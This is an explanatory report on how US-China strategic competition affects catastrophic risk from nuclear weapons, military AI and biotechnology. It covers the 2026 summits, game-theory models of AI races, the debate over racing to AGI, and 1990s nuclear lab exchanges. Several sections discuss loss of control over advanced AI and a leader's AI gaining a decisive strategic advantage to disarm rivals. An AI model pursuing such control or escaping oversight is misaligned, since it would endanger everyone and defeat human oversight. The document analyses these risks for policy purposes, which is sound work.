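# US-China rivalry and the reduction of catastrophic risk from emerging technology and military AI

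## The rivalry, the catastrophic risks and how they connect

The United States and China have the world's two largest economies and its two largest military budgets, and for about a decade each government has treated the other as its chief rival. Writers on international relations call this strategic competition, meaning a long-running rivalry between states for military, economic and technological advantage, short of war. Project Ploughshares writes in *On geopolitics and innovation* that Washington wants to keep technological primacy and Beijing wants to obtain it.

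Several of the technologies that the United States and China compete over could also cause a disaster that would badly hurt both countries. A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that does severe harm worldwide, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI). The Federation of American Scientists (2026), a Washington research group, uses a narrower definition in its global risk programme, which deals with threats that "could permanently cripple or destroy humanity". The wider definition is more useful for diplomacy because a government deciding whether to open a hotline does not need to know whether the war it fears would kill two hundred million people or everyone.

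### The technologies

Nuclear weapons come first because they already exist in large numbers and could do their damage within hours. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, warns in its guide to nuclear philanthropy that a nuclear war could kill many millions and change the course of civilisation for the worse. Two terms from nuclear strategy will recur. A country has second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Strategic stability means that neither nuclear power has reason to strike first or to race for more weapons, and it depends largely on each side's confidence in its own second-strike capability.

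Military AI is AI that armed forces use for intelligence, planning, command, cyber operations or weapons. The extreme case is an autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The worry is that software could escalate a crisis between two nuclear powers by misreading a radar track or recommending a strike faster than anyone can question it. An isolated error, such as a drone mistaking a lorry for a tank, would not be a global catastrophe. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, names nuclear command, biology and cybersecurity as fields where AI could create weaknesses that cascade into a global crisis. Its *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) is a long study of the contest with China.

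A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, one of the most pessimistic groups in the field, traces the danger of such systems to loss of control, misuse by malicious actors, war between great powers and irreversible authoritarian rule. *Converging Risks*, from the Federation of American Scientists, is less definite. It allows that AI may be a powerful civilian and military technology spreading through fallible institutions, or a path to systems that people find harder and harder to control. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in most cognitive tasks, is the extreme case of the second possibility. Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence", or SI, for advanced AI in general, so an American official who speaks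 of SI may mean quite ordinary military software.

Biotechnology belongs on the list because a pathogen altered to spread more easily would cross borders, including those of the country that made it. The same tools produce vaccines and crops, and both governments want the industry. *The Determining Elements of the New Great Power Competition* (2024), a Harvard paper, notes that China's strategy documents emphasize gene editing and synthetic biology but omit military applications. Foreign governments are therefore left to guess at any military work.

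### From open rivalry to three summits in a year

A convenient date for the turn to open rivalry is December 2017, when the first Trump administration published a National Security Strategy that called China and Russia revisionist powers. Tariffs on Chinese goods followed in 2018. The Biden administration kept most of them and in October 2022 extended the rivalry to computing, with export controls (rules that forbid or license the sale of goods and know-how abroad) on advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In the spring of 2025, early in Trump's second term, the two countries raised tariffs on each other above 100 per cent, and China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in the magnets in cars and missiles. Within weeks the two countries agreed to a truce.

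Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, then met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the first two meetings produced a framework for US$30 billion of tariff cuts, a promise of better communication about AI risks and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027. In Shenzhen the leaders agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI.

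The competition continued throughout. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Harding (2026), in *Xi Comes to Washington*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, had already described a relationship that was less likely to collapse but had little room to improve. Analysts quoted after Shenzhen in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) still thought the détente was fragile. The leaders now call their goal "constructive strategic stability", a phrase they apply to the whole relationship, including trade. Its meaning is much looser than that of the nuclear term "strategic stability".

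Taiwan is the most likely cause of a war between the United States and China. China claims the island and has never renounced using force to take it, while the United States sells Taiwan arms and leaves open whether it would fight to defend it. *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* (Ruhl, 2022) gives a US-China clash over Taiwan as its first example of great-power war. Research on the causes of war partly supports the concern about Taiwan. The review in Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report* found that states with territorial disputes or a history of rivalry go to war far more often than others, and that periods when one power is catching up with the leader look especially dangerous. But the finding about territory applies more directly to China and Taiwan than to China and the United States, which has no claim to the island and would enter the war as Taiwan's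 protector.

### How competition could raise the risk

The philosopher William MacAskill has claimed that most of the risk humanity faces comes from scenarios with a hot or cold war between great powers. Researchers at Founders Pledge and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, examined that claim in Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*. They studied seven effects of competition and sorted them into three pathways to catastrophe: more war, more accidents and more proliferation of dangerous technology. They picture governments that race for military superiority, grow paranoid about a rival's intentions and build secretive bureaucracies.

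The risk of war comes largely from the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to be safer make its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind. Suppose China's navy trains an AI system to find submarines, purely to guard its own harbours. If the system is good enough, it could also find the American submarines that carry much of the US second-strike force. American planners can see the capability but have to guess the intention, so they add missiles, and Chinese planners then face a larger arsenal, even though neither side wanted an arms race. An Atlantic Council issue brief predicts that this cycle will drive military innovation in AI, drones and autonomous weapons, and raise the stakes of any confrontation. Belfield and Ruhl (2022), in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, warn that exaggerated reports of a rival's technological edge can also cause costly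 and needless escalation.

Haste and secrecy together make accidents more likely. A government that believes it is behind has a reason to deploy a system before its engineers understand how it fails, and classification keeps out the outside critics who might have found the fault. Software adds to the danger because its failures can spread. CNAS cites NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that escaped its makers' control and did damage in Russia too.

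Rivalry leads to proliferation because states want allies and customers. Minnich (2025), in *Trump, U.S.-China competition, and the future of technology transfer*, notes that rivalry can push a dominant state to share technology within its sphere of influence, as the United States and the Soviet Union both did to rebuild their allies' industries during the Cold War. AI can spread faster through open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Anyone can then run or alter the model, and no one can recall the copies. A country that wants the world to build on its technology has good reason to encourage such releases, even if they also help people with bad intentions.

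No one has measured how large these effects are. Founders Pledge researchers report great uncertainty about the size of the seven effects and, for some of them, about the sign, meaning that more competition might reduce the danger. They still judge the effects important in expectation, and think that fiercer competition probably raises catastrophic risk through most of the pathways.

In the charity's other study, on great-power conflict, researchers did estimate the risk numerically. They combined three models: the historical rate of roughly two major wars a century, a statistical distribution in which most wars are small and a few are enormous, and a model that assumes a much lower danger since 1945. Weighting each model by their confidence in it, they estimated about a one-in-three chance of a major war in the next hundred years. The figure covers all the great powers, including India and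 Russia, and depends on the weights, so it is a poor guide to the risk of war between the US and China in any given decade. More relevant here, the researchers also modelled five routes from tension to existential catastrophe, and Founders Pledge found most of the risk in those that involve a breakdown of international cooperation or emerging technologies such as advanced AI. Two of the five routes do not require a war. Even if the US and China never fight, harm can follow if mistrust stops them from agreeing on how to handle a dangerous technology.

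### How competition could lower it

Competition speeds up technology of every kind, including technology that protects people. A state that fears a biological attack has reason to pay for disease surveillance and faster vaccines, and one that fears sabotage will harden its power grid. Rivalry also produces deterrence. No two great powers have fought a war on the scale of the Second World War since 1945, and one common explanation is fear of nuclear retaliation, although its effect is hard to separate from that of other possible causes.

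CNAS goes further, arguing that China has a deficient AI safety culture and little willingness to bargain, so near-equality between the two countries would set off a race to the bottom. It therefore considers it safer for the United States to extend its lead as far as it can. Whether this is safer depends largely on whether the leader would use its lead to be more cautious, and whether the follower would accept second place or take bigger risks to catch up. In the formal model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the follower's choice depends on how hostile the two sides are. This weakens the case for extending the US lead, because doing so is likely to increase hostility.

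Rivalry also gives both governments something to talk about. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, a commentary on the National University of Singapore's website, finds common ground in self-preservation, because great powers and big companies want to exploit AI for their own advantage but no responsible country wants to unleash a disaster. CNAS expects little from negotiations. In April 2025, before the three summits, it ranked catastrophic risk as the most promising of the four fields it examined for US-China cooperation, but graded it only "medium-low".

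### Why agreement is hard

The United States and China would both lose from a catastrophe, yet they agree on little, and rivalry is only part of the reason. *Forecasting the Future Impact of Emerging Technologies on International Stability* (2022) attributes the scarcity of arms control to the speed of innovation and uncertainty about what the new weapons will do, as well as to great-power competition. Still, each state's interest in its own security and prosperity hinders agreement in at least five ways.

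States often care about relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with a rival. When an American firm sells an AI chip to a Chinese buyer, both benefit. Washington may forbid the sale anyway, because the buyer's extra computing power could matter more to the balance of power between the countries than the seller's profit. The Munich Security Conference has observed that states now use semiconductors to prevail in geopolitical competition instead of to generate mutual prosperity. The same concern applies to safety measures. A joint pause in a dangerous activity protects both countries, but the one that is ahead may give up more.

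Rivals can be afraid to share information even when sharing would help them. A US officer who wanted to warn China about a fault in software that screens missile warnings, for example, would have to explain what the software does and where it fails, which any intelligence service would like to know. Sharing can sometimes be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* models one in which the weaker competitor gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

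Linkage means making cooperation on one matter depend on concessions in another. Trump has called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip" with China, and in September 2026, as Harding noted, a White House review was still holding up a package worth more than $14 billion. Harding wants Taiwan policy kept out of any bargaining with Beijing. Linkage can close a channel that is useful for reducing risk because of an unrelated dispute. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, presented the pledge on military AI as free of linkage, telling an interviewer that it had "nothing to do with competition". The next crisis over Taiwan or chips would be better evidence of whether that is true than his statement is.

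Commercial pressure has less obvious effects. Beall (2025), testifying to a committee of the US House of Representatives, described a race with China for commercial dominance in AI that would bring the winner an economic, military and geopolitical edge. In such a race, a firm that slows down for safety can look like a national liability. Commercial issues also take up the leaders' attention. Trump planned to use the Shenzhen summit to ask Xi to do more for American farmers, and a consultant whom Ng interviewed said that farm trade was far easier to advance than AI or chip controls. The consultant added that easy deals can build trust for harder ones. That may be true, but a summit can also end with only the easy deals made.

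Finally, there is often no verification, meaning no way for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show whether an officer considered a target that an algorithm proposed or approved it out of habit. After the Shenzhen pledge, neither government explained how it would work in practice, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Harding had advised American officials before the pledge to doubt that guardrails without verification or enforcement would constrain China, and Chinese officials have the same reason to doubt American promises.

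### Channels for talking, and four questions

Governments that cannot yet limit their weapons can still take confidence-building measures, such as notifications, hotlines and visits, which lower the risk of misreading the other side without limiting forces. They prepare these measures in three kinds of talks. Track 1 is between governments, track 1.5 mixes officials with private experts, and track 2 involves only private experts, often retired officials, scientists or businesspeople. Only track 1 can commit a state. The unofficial tracks are useful mostly when official talks have stalled, because people with no power to make concessions can explore ideas without their governments losing face.

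Unofficial dialogues run on little money. Founders Pledge puts philanthropic funding for those involving the United States at $1 million to $4 million a year. Its *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season*, written for prospective donors, says the only US-China dialogue on strategic nuclear issues nearly collapsed for lack of funds before a $200,000 grant let Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, resume it. The charity funds such talks and raises money for them, so its view that they are among the best uses of a donation warrants some caution. Evidence that talks of any kind reduce risk has to come from what happened when the two countries tried them.

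Nine such attempts, from exchanges on nuclear safety in the 1990s to the AI talks of 2026, can be compared by asking the same four questions about each: what risk was at stake, what each side wanted for its security and its economy, what the two governments agreed to or refused, and what the evidence shows about the effect.

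## Models of a technology race between two rivals

How careful a country is with a dangerous technology depends partly on what it expects its rival to do. Researchers have studied this problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models show which assumptions lead to which conclusions, but they cannot give the real probability of a disaster because the modellers pick the numbers themselves. The political argument over whether the United States should race China to superintelligence depends on many of the same assumptions.

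### Giving up safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference, because the race is over before they finish.

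A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities are random, with every value between 0 and m equally likely. When m is large, capabilities differ so much that skipping precautions seldom changes the result, but when m is small, a team can win the race by being a little less careful.

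Suppose neither of two teams knows its own capability or its rival's. A laboratory may know its budget and staff very well and still not know how hard the problem is. If both teams have settled on the same s, each wins half the time. Now suppose one team considers cutting its safety by a small amount, x. Its chance of winning rises by x/m. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, because its own AI would bring it s on average and the rival's AI only s(1 − e). The expected gain is therefore x × s × e/m. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by x/2. The gain and the loss are equal when s = m/(2e), or the teams choose full safety if that formula gives more than 1. In either case, neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

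With m = 1 and e = 1, each of the two teams chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. It falls to 33 per cent at e = 0.75 and to zero at e = 0.5. In this model, the danger can therefore disappear while the two sides are still hostile, as long as they dislike losing no more than half as much as they dislike a catastrophe. Adding teams raises the risk, because the safety level for n teams is m/(ne). Five teams with m = 1 and e = 1 would run an 80 per cent risk, which matters for a contest in which each country has several competing laboratories.

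The result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues concerns information. For two teams with m = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Teams know nothing | Each team knows only its own capability | Both teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

To see why knowing a rival's position can raise the risk, suppose the leader is ahead by a gap g and has chosen safety s. The laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − g. Winning that way is worth about s − g to the laggard, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = g/e, and any more safety than that would give the laggard a reason to overtake. If e = 1 and the gap is 0.1, the leader chooses safety of only 0.1 and runs a 90 per cent risk. Two random capabilities between 0 and 1 are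 a third apart on average, which gives the 67 per cent in the table. Teams that know neither side's capability are more careful because each may be far ahead or far behind, and in either case cutting safety would gain it nothing. A team that knows only its own capability takes the risk of cutting safety if that capability is low.

Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy hinders trust, which is one of the few means they see of lowering enmity (e). The teams in their model also make a single choice and cannot wait, bargain or inspect each other's work. For these reasons, it would be rash to conclude that Washington and Beijing should withhold information from each other.

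### A laggard with a chance of winning

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a race in which two states can wait before deploying a technology. Each state moves through three levels of knowledge. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it without any risk of disaster. A state at level 1 or 2 can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At level 2 it can also choose a weaker version that it understands better and is less likely to cause a disaster. In every period both states have the same chance of moving up a level, so the state that is behind may catch up. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's utility by e, which is always less than 1.

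If two states are tied at level 2 and both wait for level 3, each will lose the race half the time, for an average loss of e/2. If one of them tries the weaker version early, the attempt has a chance p of ending the race, by victory or disaster, and a chance d of causing a disaster. Trying early reduces the state's expected loss from losing the race by p × e/2 but adds an expected loss of d from disaster. Both states therefore wait as long as p × e is no more than 2d. If p is 10 per cent and d is 1 per cent, they wait when e is 0.2 or less. When e is higher, at least one state deploys the technology before it is safe.

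A state that is behind faces a harder choice, because it will probably lose if it waits, but it can only build a version it barely understands. When enmity is moderate, or when the early technology seldom works, the laggard holds back. Catching up then raises the risk, because two states at level 2 will both deploy the weaker version. When enmity is high and the early technology works fairly well, the laggard deploys it anyway. The leader may then take more risk too, hoping to end the race before its rival has an accident. In this case, catching up makes the world safer, because the laggard can get the same performance from a version it understands. The paper compares this to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up, and those neck and neck would rather not risk being caught cheating, but a runner slightly behind can win only by cheating.

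The model bears on CNAS's case for a longer US lead. In it, a lead is safest when it is so large that the laggard has little chance even if it gambles. A smaller lead over a capable and hostile rival can be more dangerous than no lead. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe warn against using this result as a guide to widening or closing gaps, and think reducing enmity may work better. In their model, more enmity never makes the race safer, whatever the values of the other parameters.

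Safety research can also make disaster more likely. In one of the paper's examples, e is 0.3, the weaker version carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster, and each state has a 25 per cent chance per period of learning more. If the most powerful version carries a 21 per cent risk, both states refrain from using it, and the race has only about a 4 per cent chance of ending in disaster. If researchers then cut the risk of the most powerful version to 16 per cent, both states deploy it immediately, and the chance of disaster rises to about 17 per cent. This is risk compensation, in which people respond to a safer product by using it more recklessly.

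The effect is weaker between bitter enemies, because they would deploy the dangerous version anyway, so any improvement helps. It could matter for autonomous weapons, which the major armed forces have hesitated to field for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. A partial fix might be enough to end that hesitation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* therefore suggests that researchers sometimes hold back a small safety advance until they have a large one, or work on making the less powerful version safer. This advice complicates the case for American and Chinese scientists sharing safety research, but it rests on a model in which governments know the risks precisely. Real governments may overestimate or underestimate how dangerous a technology is, and a safety finding can correct either error.

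Two models from 2026 address more directly whether rivals could refrain from racing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), each of two countries chooses between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Racing is safe 85 per cent of the time. Two equally matched countries that both pause can each expect 1 − W/2. If the payoff from a disaster is 0, a country that breaks away and races alone can expect at most 0.85, even if it is certain to win. It gains by racing only if W is more than 0.3, so a selfish government might prefer a moratorium if it thought the winner's advantage was small or the risk of disaster was large.

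*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines what would make restraint among AI firms last. Rivals can see a firm's internal capabilities only after it deploys them. The longer that lag, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break an understanding to go slowly. Information therefore makes things safer in this model, the reverse of the 2013 result, because two countries that have agreed to slow down need to see each other's progress. In an unrestrained race, knowing how close a rival is can make both sides more reckless.

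### The argument for racing

The political argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a state as racing only if its decisions about frontier AI come mainly from the aim of reaching AGI before anyone else. By that definition, a country that wants a large AI industry is not necessarily racing.

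Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. His argument has three main premises.

In one model, whichever rival develops advanced AI first wins everything. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps. Once AI systems can do AI research, progress no longer depends on the supply of human experts, so a small lead keeps growing. The leader then uses its superior AI to design weapons, break into enemy networks and expand its factories. Eventually it can disarm its opponents with little harm to itself, a position known as a decisive strategic advantage. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of a few months might be enough, and that the advantage would hold even against a country with nuclear weapons.

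He also expected China to compete. He thought it had a clear path to a serious challenge and would be formidable once the Communist Party mobilised for the race. In his view, if the United States then held back, it would only hand victory to a dictatorship that might use superintelligence to make its rule permanent.

Finally, he believed that the leader could use its lead to improve safety. A healthy margin would let the United States "cash in" part of it by pausing to do extra work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as its designers and users intend. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a promise of non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

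Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice of whether to race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. They then argue that racing is much more dangerous than its supporters admit, and lower each country's payoff from 2 to 1 when both race.

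That change alone does not defeat the argument, because 1 is still better than 0. A country that is sure its rival will race should still race, unless losing control of AI would be worse than losing to the rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that it might be, but leave open what a country should do if it is certain its rival is racing. Their main reply is that no country has that certainty, because each country's actions affect the other's decision.

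People also disagree about whether it would be worse to lose control of AI or to lose the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind. In the formal models, such officials would have an e close to 1, where the danger is greatest.

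### Would the winner really win?

The first premise holds only if one country makes a leap in capability that competitors cannot quickly match. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think progress may be more continuous. If AI advances through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. A large gap would also be hard to maintain. On a five-step scale of computer security, AI companies are generally thought to be at step two or three, well short of the level needed to stop a determined state from stealing a model. A rival can also train its own system on the outputs of the leader's system, or sabotage the leader's work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that the gap could grow if AI systems discover better algorithms fast enough.

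In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a very large lead would cancel nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the enemy's nuclear weapons on the first attempt, with a plan it could never test under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its control systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. Fearon worries more that AGI would help small groups make weapons of mass destruction. If he is right, the prize for winning is smaller than Aschenbrenner assumed, and W in the moratorium model falls.

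Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone can know this. They compare humans speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon's argument also does not remove the danger of war. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that fears its rival will soon be safe from nuclear retaliation may strike first, even if the fear is mistaken.

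In two other papers in the collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race is more dangerous. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which neither side knows what the other can do, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, thinks the speed itself is the problem, because competition already leads companies to cut corners and the consequences get worse as the systems improve. Both could be partly right, since Kreps is mostly concerned with states miscalculating their way into a war, while Brundage also worries about accidents and misuse. But Kreps's proposal requires openness, and a race gives both sides a reason to hide their work.

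### Could a lead buy safety?

The 2013 model gives Aschenbrenner's third premise some support. When capabilities are public, the leader uses its whole lead to take precautions, so a larger lead makes the result safer. However, the model assumes that the leader knows exactly how far ahead it is and wants to avoid a disaster for its own sake.

Rendall and colleagues question whether the United States would behave like that. They see little sign that the Trump administration, which has announced a goal of global AI dominance, cares whether superintelligence would be aligned. Aschenbrenner's plan also requires China to let the United States pull ahead without starting a preventive war, and then to accept American terms or be forced to, with consequences Washington would accept. They add that an American monopoly could equally help a would-be dictator in the United States.

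Racing also makes safety work harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much of this work consists of testing whether a system is dangerous, and the tests are of little use if nobody can stop development when a system proves dangerous. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it.

Supporters of racing reasonably answer that slower AI progress could also slow safety progress, because safety researchers need powerful systems to study and may need them as assistants. This argument is strongest for alignment, which is a technical problem. But aligned AI could still help a tyrant seize power or provoke a preventive war. Governments would have to address those dangers through laws and agreements, which take more time than a race allows.

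### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The premise that China will race whatever the United States does includes a claim about the present, that China is already trying to reach superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of them believe it, and others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have better information than the public and a commercial interest in avoiding regulation. *When the chips are down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines those companies' role.

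The language of racing is common in the United States. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, the White House gave its 2025 AI plan the title *Winning the Race*, and in September 2026 Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" American policy has been less consistent. The government has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a race for world domination.

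Rendall and colleagues find no comparable public campaign in Beijing, and do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Published Chinese policy is consistent with these findings. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life, but none for superintelligence. Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also released leading models with open weights in 2025. If the Chinese government had expected a lead of a few months to decide who would rule the world, it would have had good reason to stop these releases, although the wish to gain users abroad may have outweighed that reason.

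Evidence on the other side comes mainly from companies. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba with Meta among the established firms that explicitly aim at superintelligence, and cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective. In October 2025 NBC News reported that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence and that some Americans had noticed. Alibaba's goal is not a national strategy, but the Chinese state could adopt it, and has more power over its firms than Washington has over American ones. The state could also run a secret programme. A government would be publicly silent whether it had no such plan or was hiding one.

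On balance, the public evidence suggests that China wants to be a leading AI power and that some of its firms want superintelligence, but not that the government has organised a race to get there first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reached a similar judgement about both countries in 2025. It is harder to assess whether China would race even if the United States held back. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel forced to race if Americans keep talking about a race, in which case expecting China to race would help to bring that about. A supporter of racing can answer that the benefits of getting there first would tempt China anyway. Nobody has seen how China would respond to American restraint on frontier AI, because the US government has not tried it.

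## Nuclear safety exchanges in the 1990s and the Cox Report

The formal models leave some doubt about whether a country should help its rival with safety. The United States and China faced this choice over nuclear weapons long before AI. In the 1990s, scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together on guarding nuclear materials and monitoring a ban on nuclear tests. The work ended in 1999, after a US congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the laboratories have never resumed it.

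### Why lock a rival's warheads?

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear warhead without a code. The United States began installing PALs in the early 1960s, mainly on warheads it kept in Europe, where it feared allied troops or a rebellious officer might seize one. The early PALs were little more than combination locks. Later versions sit deep inside the warhead, where a thief cannot easily bypass them, and disable the warhead after several wrong codes.

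A PAL does not protect a warhead from accidents such as a fire after a plane crash. Designers guard against these by using insensitive high explosive, which rarely detonates in a fire or a fall. They also aim for one-point safety, which means the warhead will not produce a significant nuclear yield if its conventional explosive detonates at any single point.

The United States has a selfish reason to want coded locks on Chinese warheads. A missile fired by a mutinous Chinese crew would kill as many Americans as one fired on orders from Beijing, and Washington might retaliate before learning that the launch was unauthorized. Locks lower that risk without weakening China's deterrent, because the Chinese government still has the codes. However, a government that trusts its locks may keep warheads mounted on missiles instead of in storage, which makes a hasty launch easier.

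In 1982, Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited the Chinese test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen, and his hosts asked for help with permissive action links (PALs). Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Agnew took the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials refused it, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

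The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a weak argument against sharing nuclear safety technology with China. It bars nuclear powers from helping other states acquire nuclear weapons, but it counts China as a nuclear power because China tested a bomb before 1967. US laws on secret weapons data were a more serious obstacle. In 2007 David Sanger and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* that the Clinton administration had also refused to share permissive action links (PALs), which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, with China for fear of revealing too much about American weapons.

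### What the laboratories did together

Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped start the exchanges. After the collapse of the Soviet Union, he worried that China might be guarding its nuclear materials as badly as Russia was. When he visited a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing in March 1994, he found safety and security practices "lax or non-existent". The US government also wanted China to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and to stop giving nuclear assistance to Pakistan and Iran.

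Hecker and his colleagues described what they had learned about Chinese warheads in a paper for the Energy Department that May. Chinese designers had apparently put reliability first and relied on careful handling for safety. Their weapons seemed to lack one-point safety and insensitive explosives. The Los Alamos scientists also thought that Russia might already have helped China with PALs. If it had, the United States had lost some influence by refusing to share PALs and had not kept them out of China.

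When Hecker and four colleagues visited the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, in October 1994, their hosts proposed eight subjects for joint work. One was safeguards, the measures that show whether nuclear material has gone missing. Others included laser fusion, shock-wave physics, computing and the commercial use of laboratory technology. The Chinese scientists also expressed interest in making warheads safer. Joint research appealed to China, which was still fairly poor, because it would strengthen the country's science at a lower cost.

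The State Department authorised the exchanges in July 1994 but limited them at first to nonproliferation and safeguards. This excluded joint work on warhead safety, the subject most relevant to an accidental nuclear explosion, and most of the basic science the Chinese wanted. Earlier that year the Energy Department had turned down a Chinese request to see the Nevada test site, although China had shown American weapons scientists its own test site at Lop Nur in 1990.

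Nancy Prindle, who managed the China projects at Sandia, describes the programme in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998). The three US weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, worked mainly with the China Academy of Engineering Physics. The civilian China Institute of Atomic Energy joined some of the projects. Officials from six US government bodies supervised the American side. Each country paid its own costs, whereas the United States sent money to Russian laboratories in a similar programme.

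The largest project was a demonstration of how to protect and account for nuclear material, held at the civilian institute in the summer of 1998. The Chinese supplied a vault-like room, the nuclear material and instruments that measure it without damaging it. The Americans supplied sensors, a computer that controlled entry and alarms, and software that tracked the stock. Together these could show who had entered the room and whether anything was missing.

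For test-ban monitoring, scientists from both countries compared computer models that trace radioactive material in the air back to its source. The Americans also proposed a joint study of the ground tremors from mining explosions, so that analysts would not mistake a mine blast for a nuclear test. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because the data might have helped outsiders work out how powerful those tests had been. The weapons academy also declined, saying the study was outside its remit.

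A workshop on export controls in August 1997 was more successful. Eighteen scientists travelled 28 hours to Beijing to learn how American weapons experts help their government decide which nuclear goods to control. The US embassy told the organisers that the workshop was its "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear establishment.

### The Cox Report

The exchanges ended because of a congressional inquiry that began as an investigation of satellite launches. American companies had been launching satellites on Chinese rockets, and in June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to find out whether the companies had given China missile technology. Two of the companies, Loral and Hughes, later paid $14 million and $32 million to settle charges that they had broken export rules.

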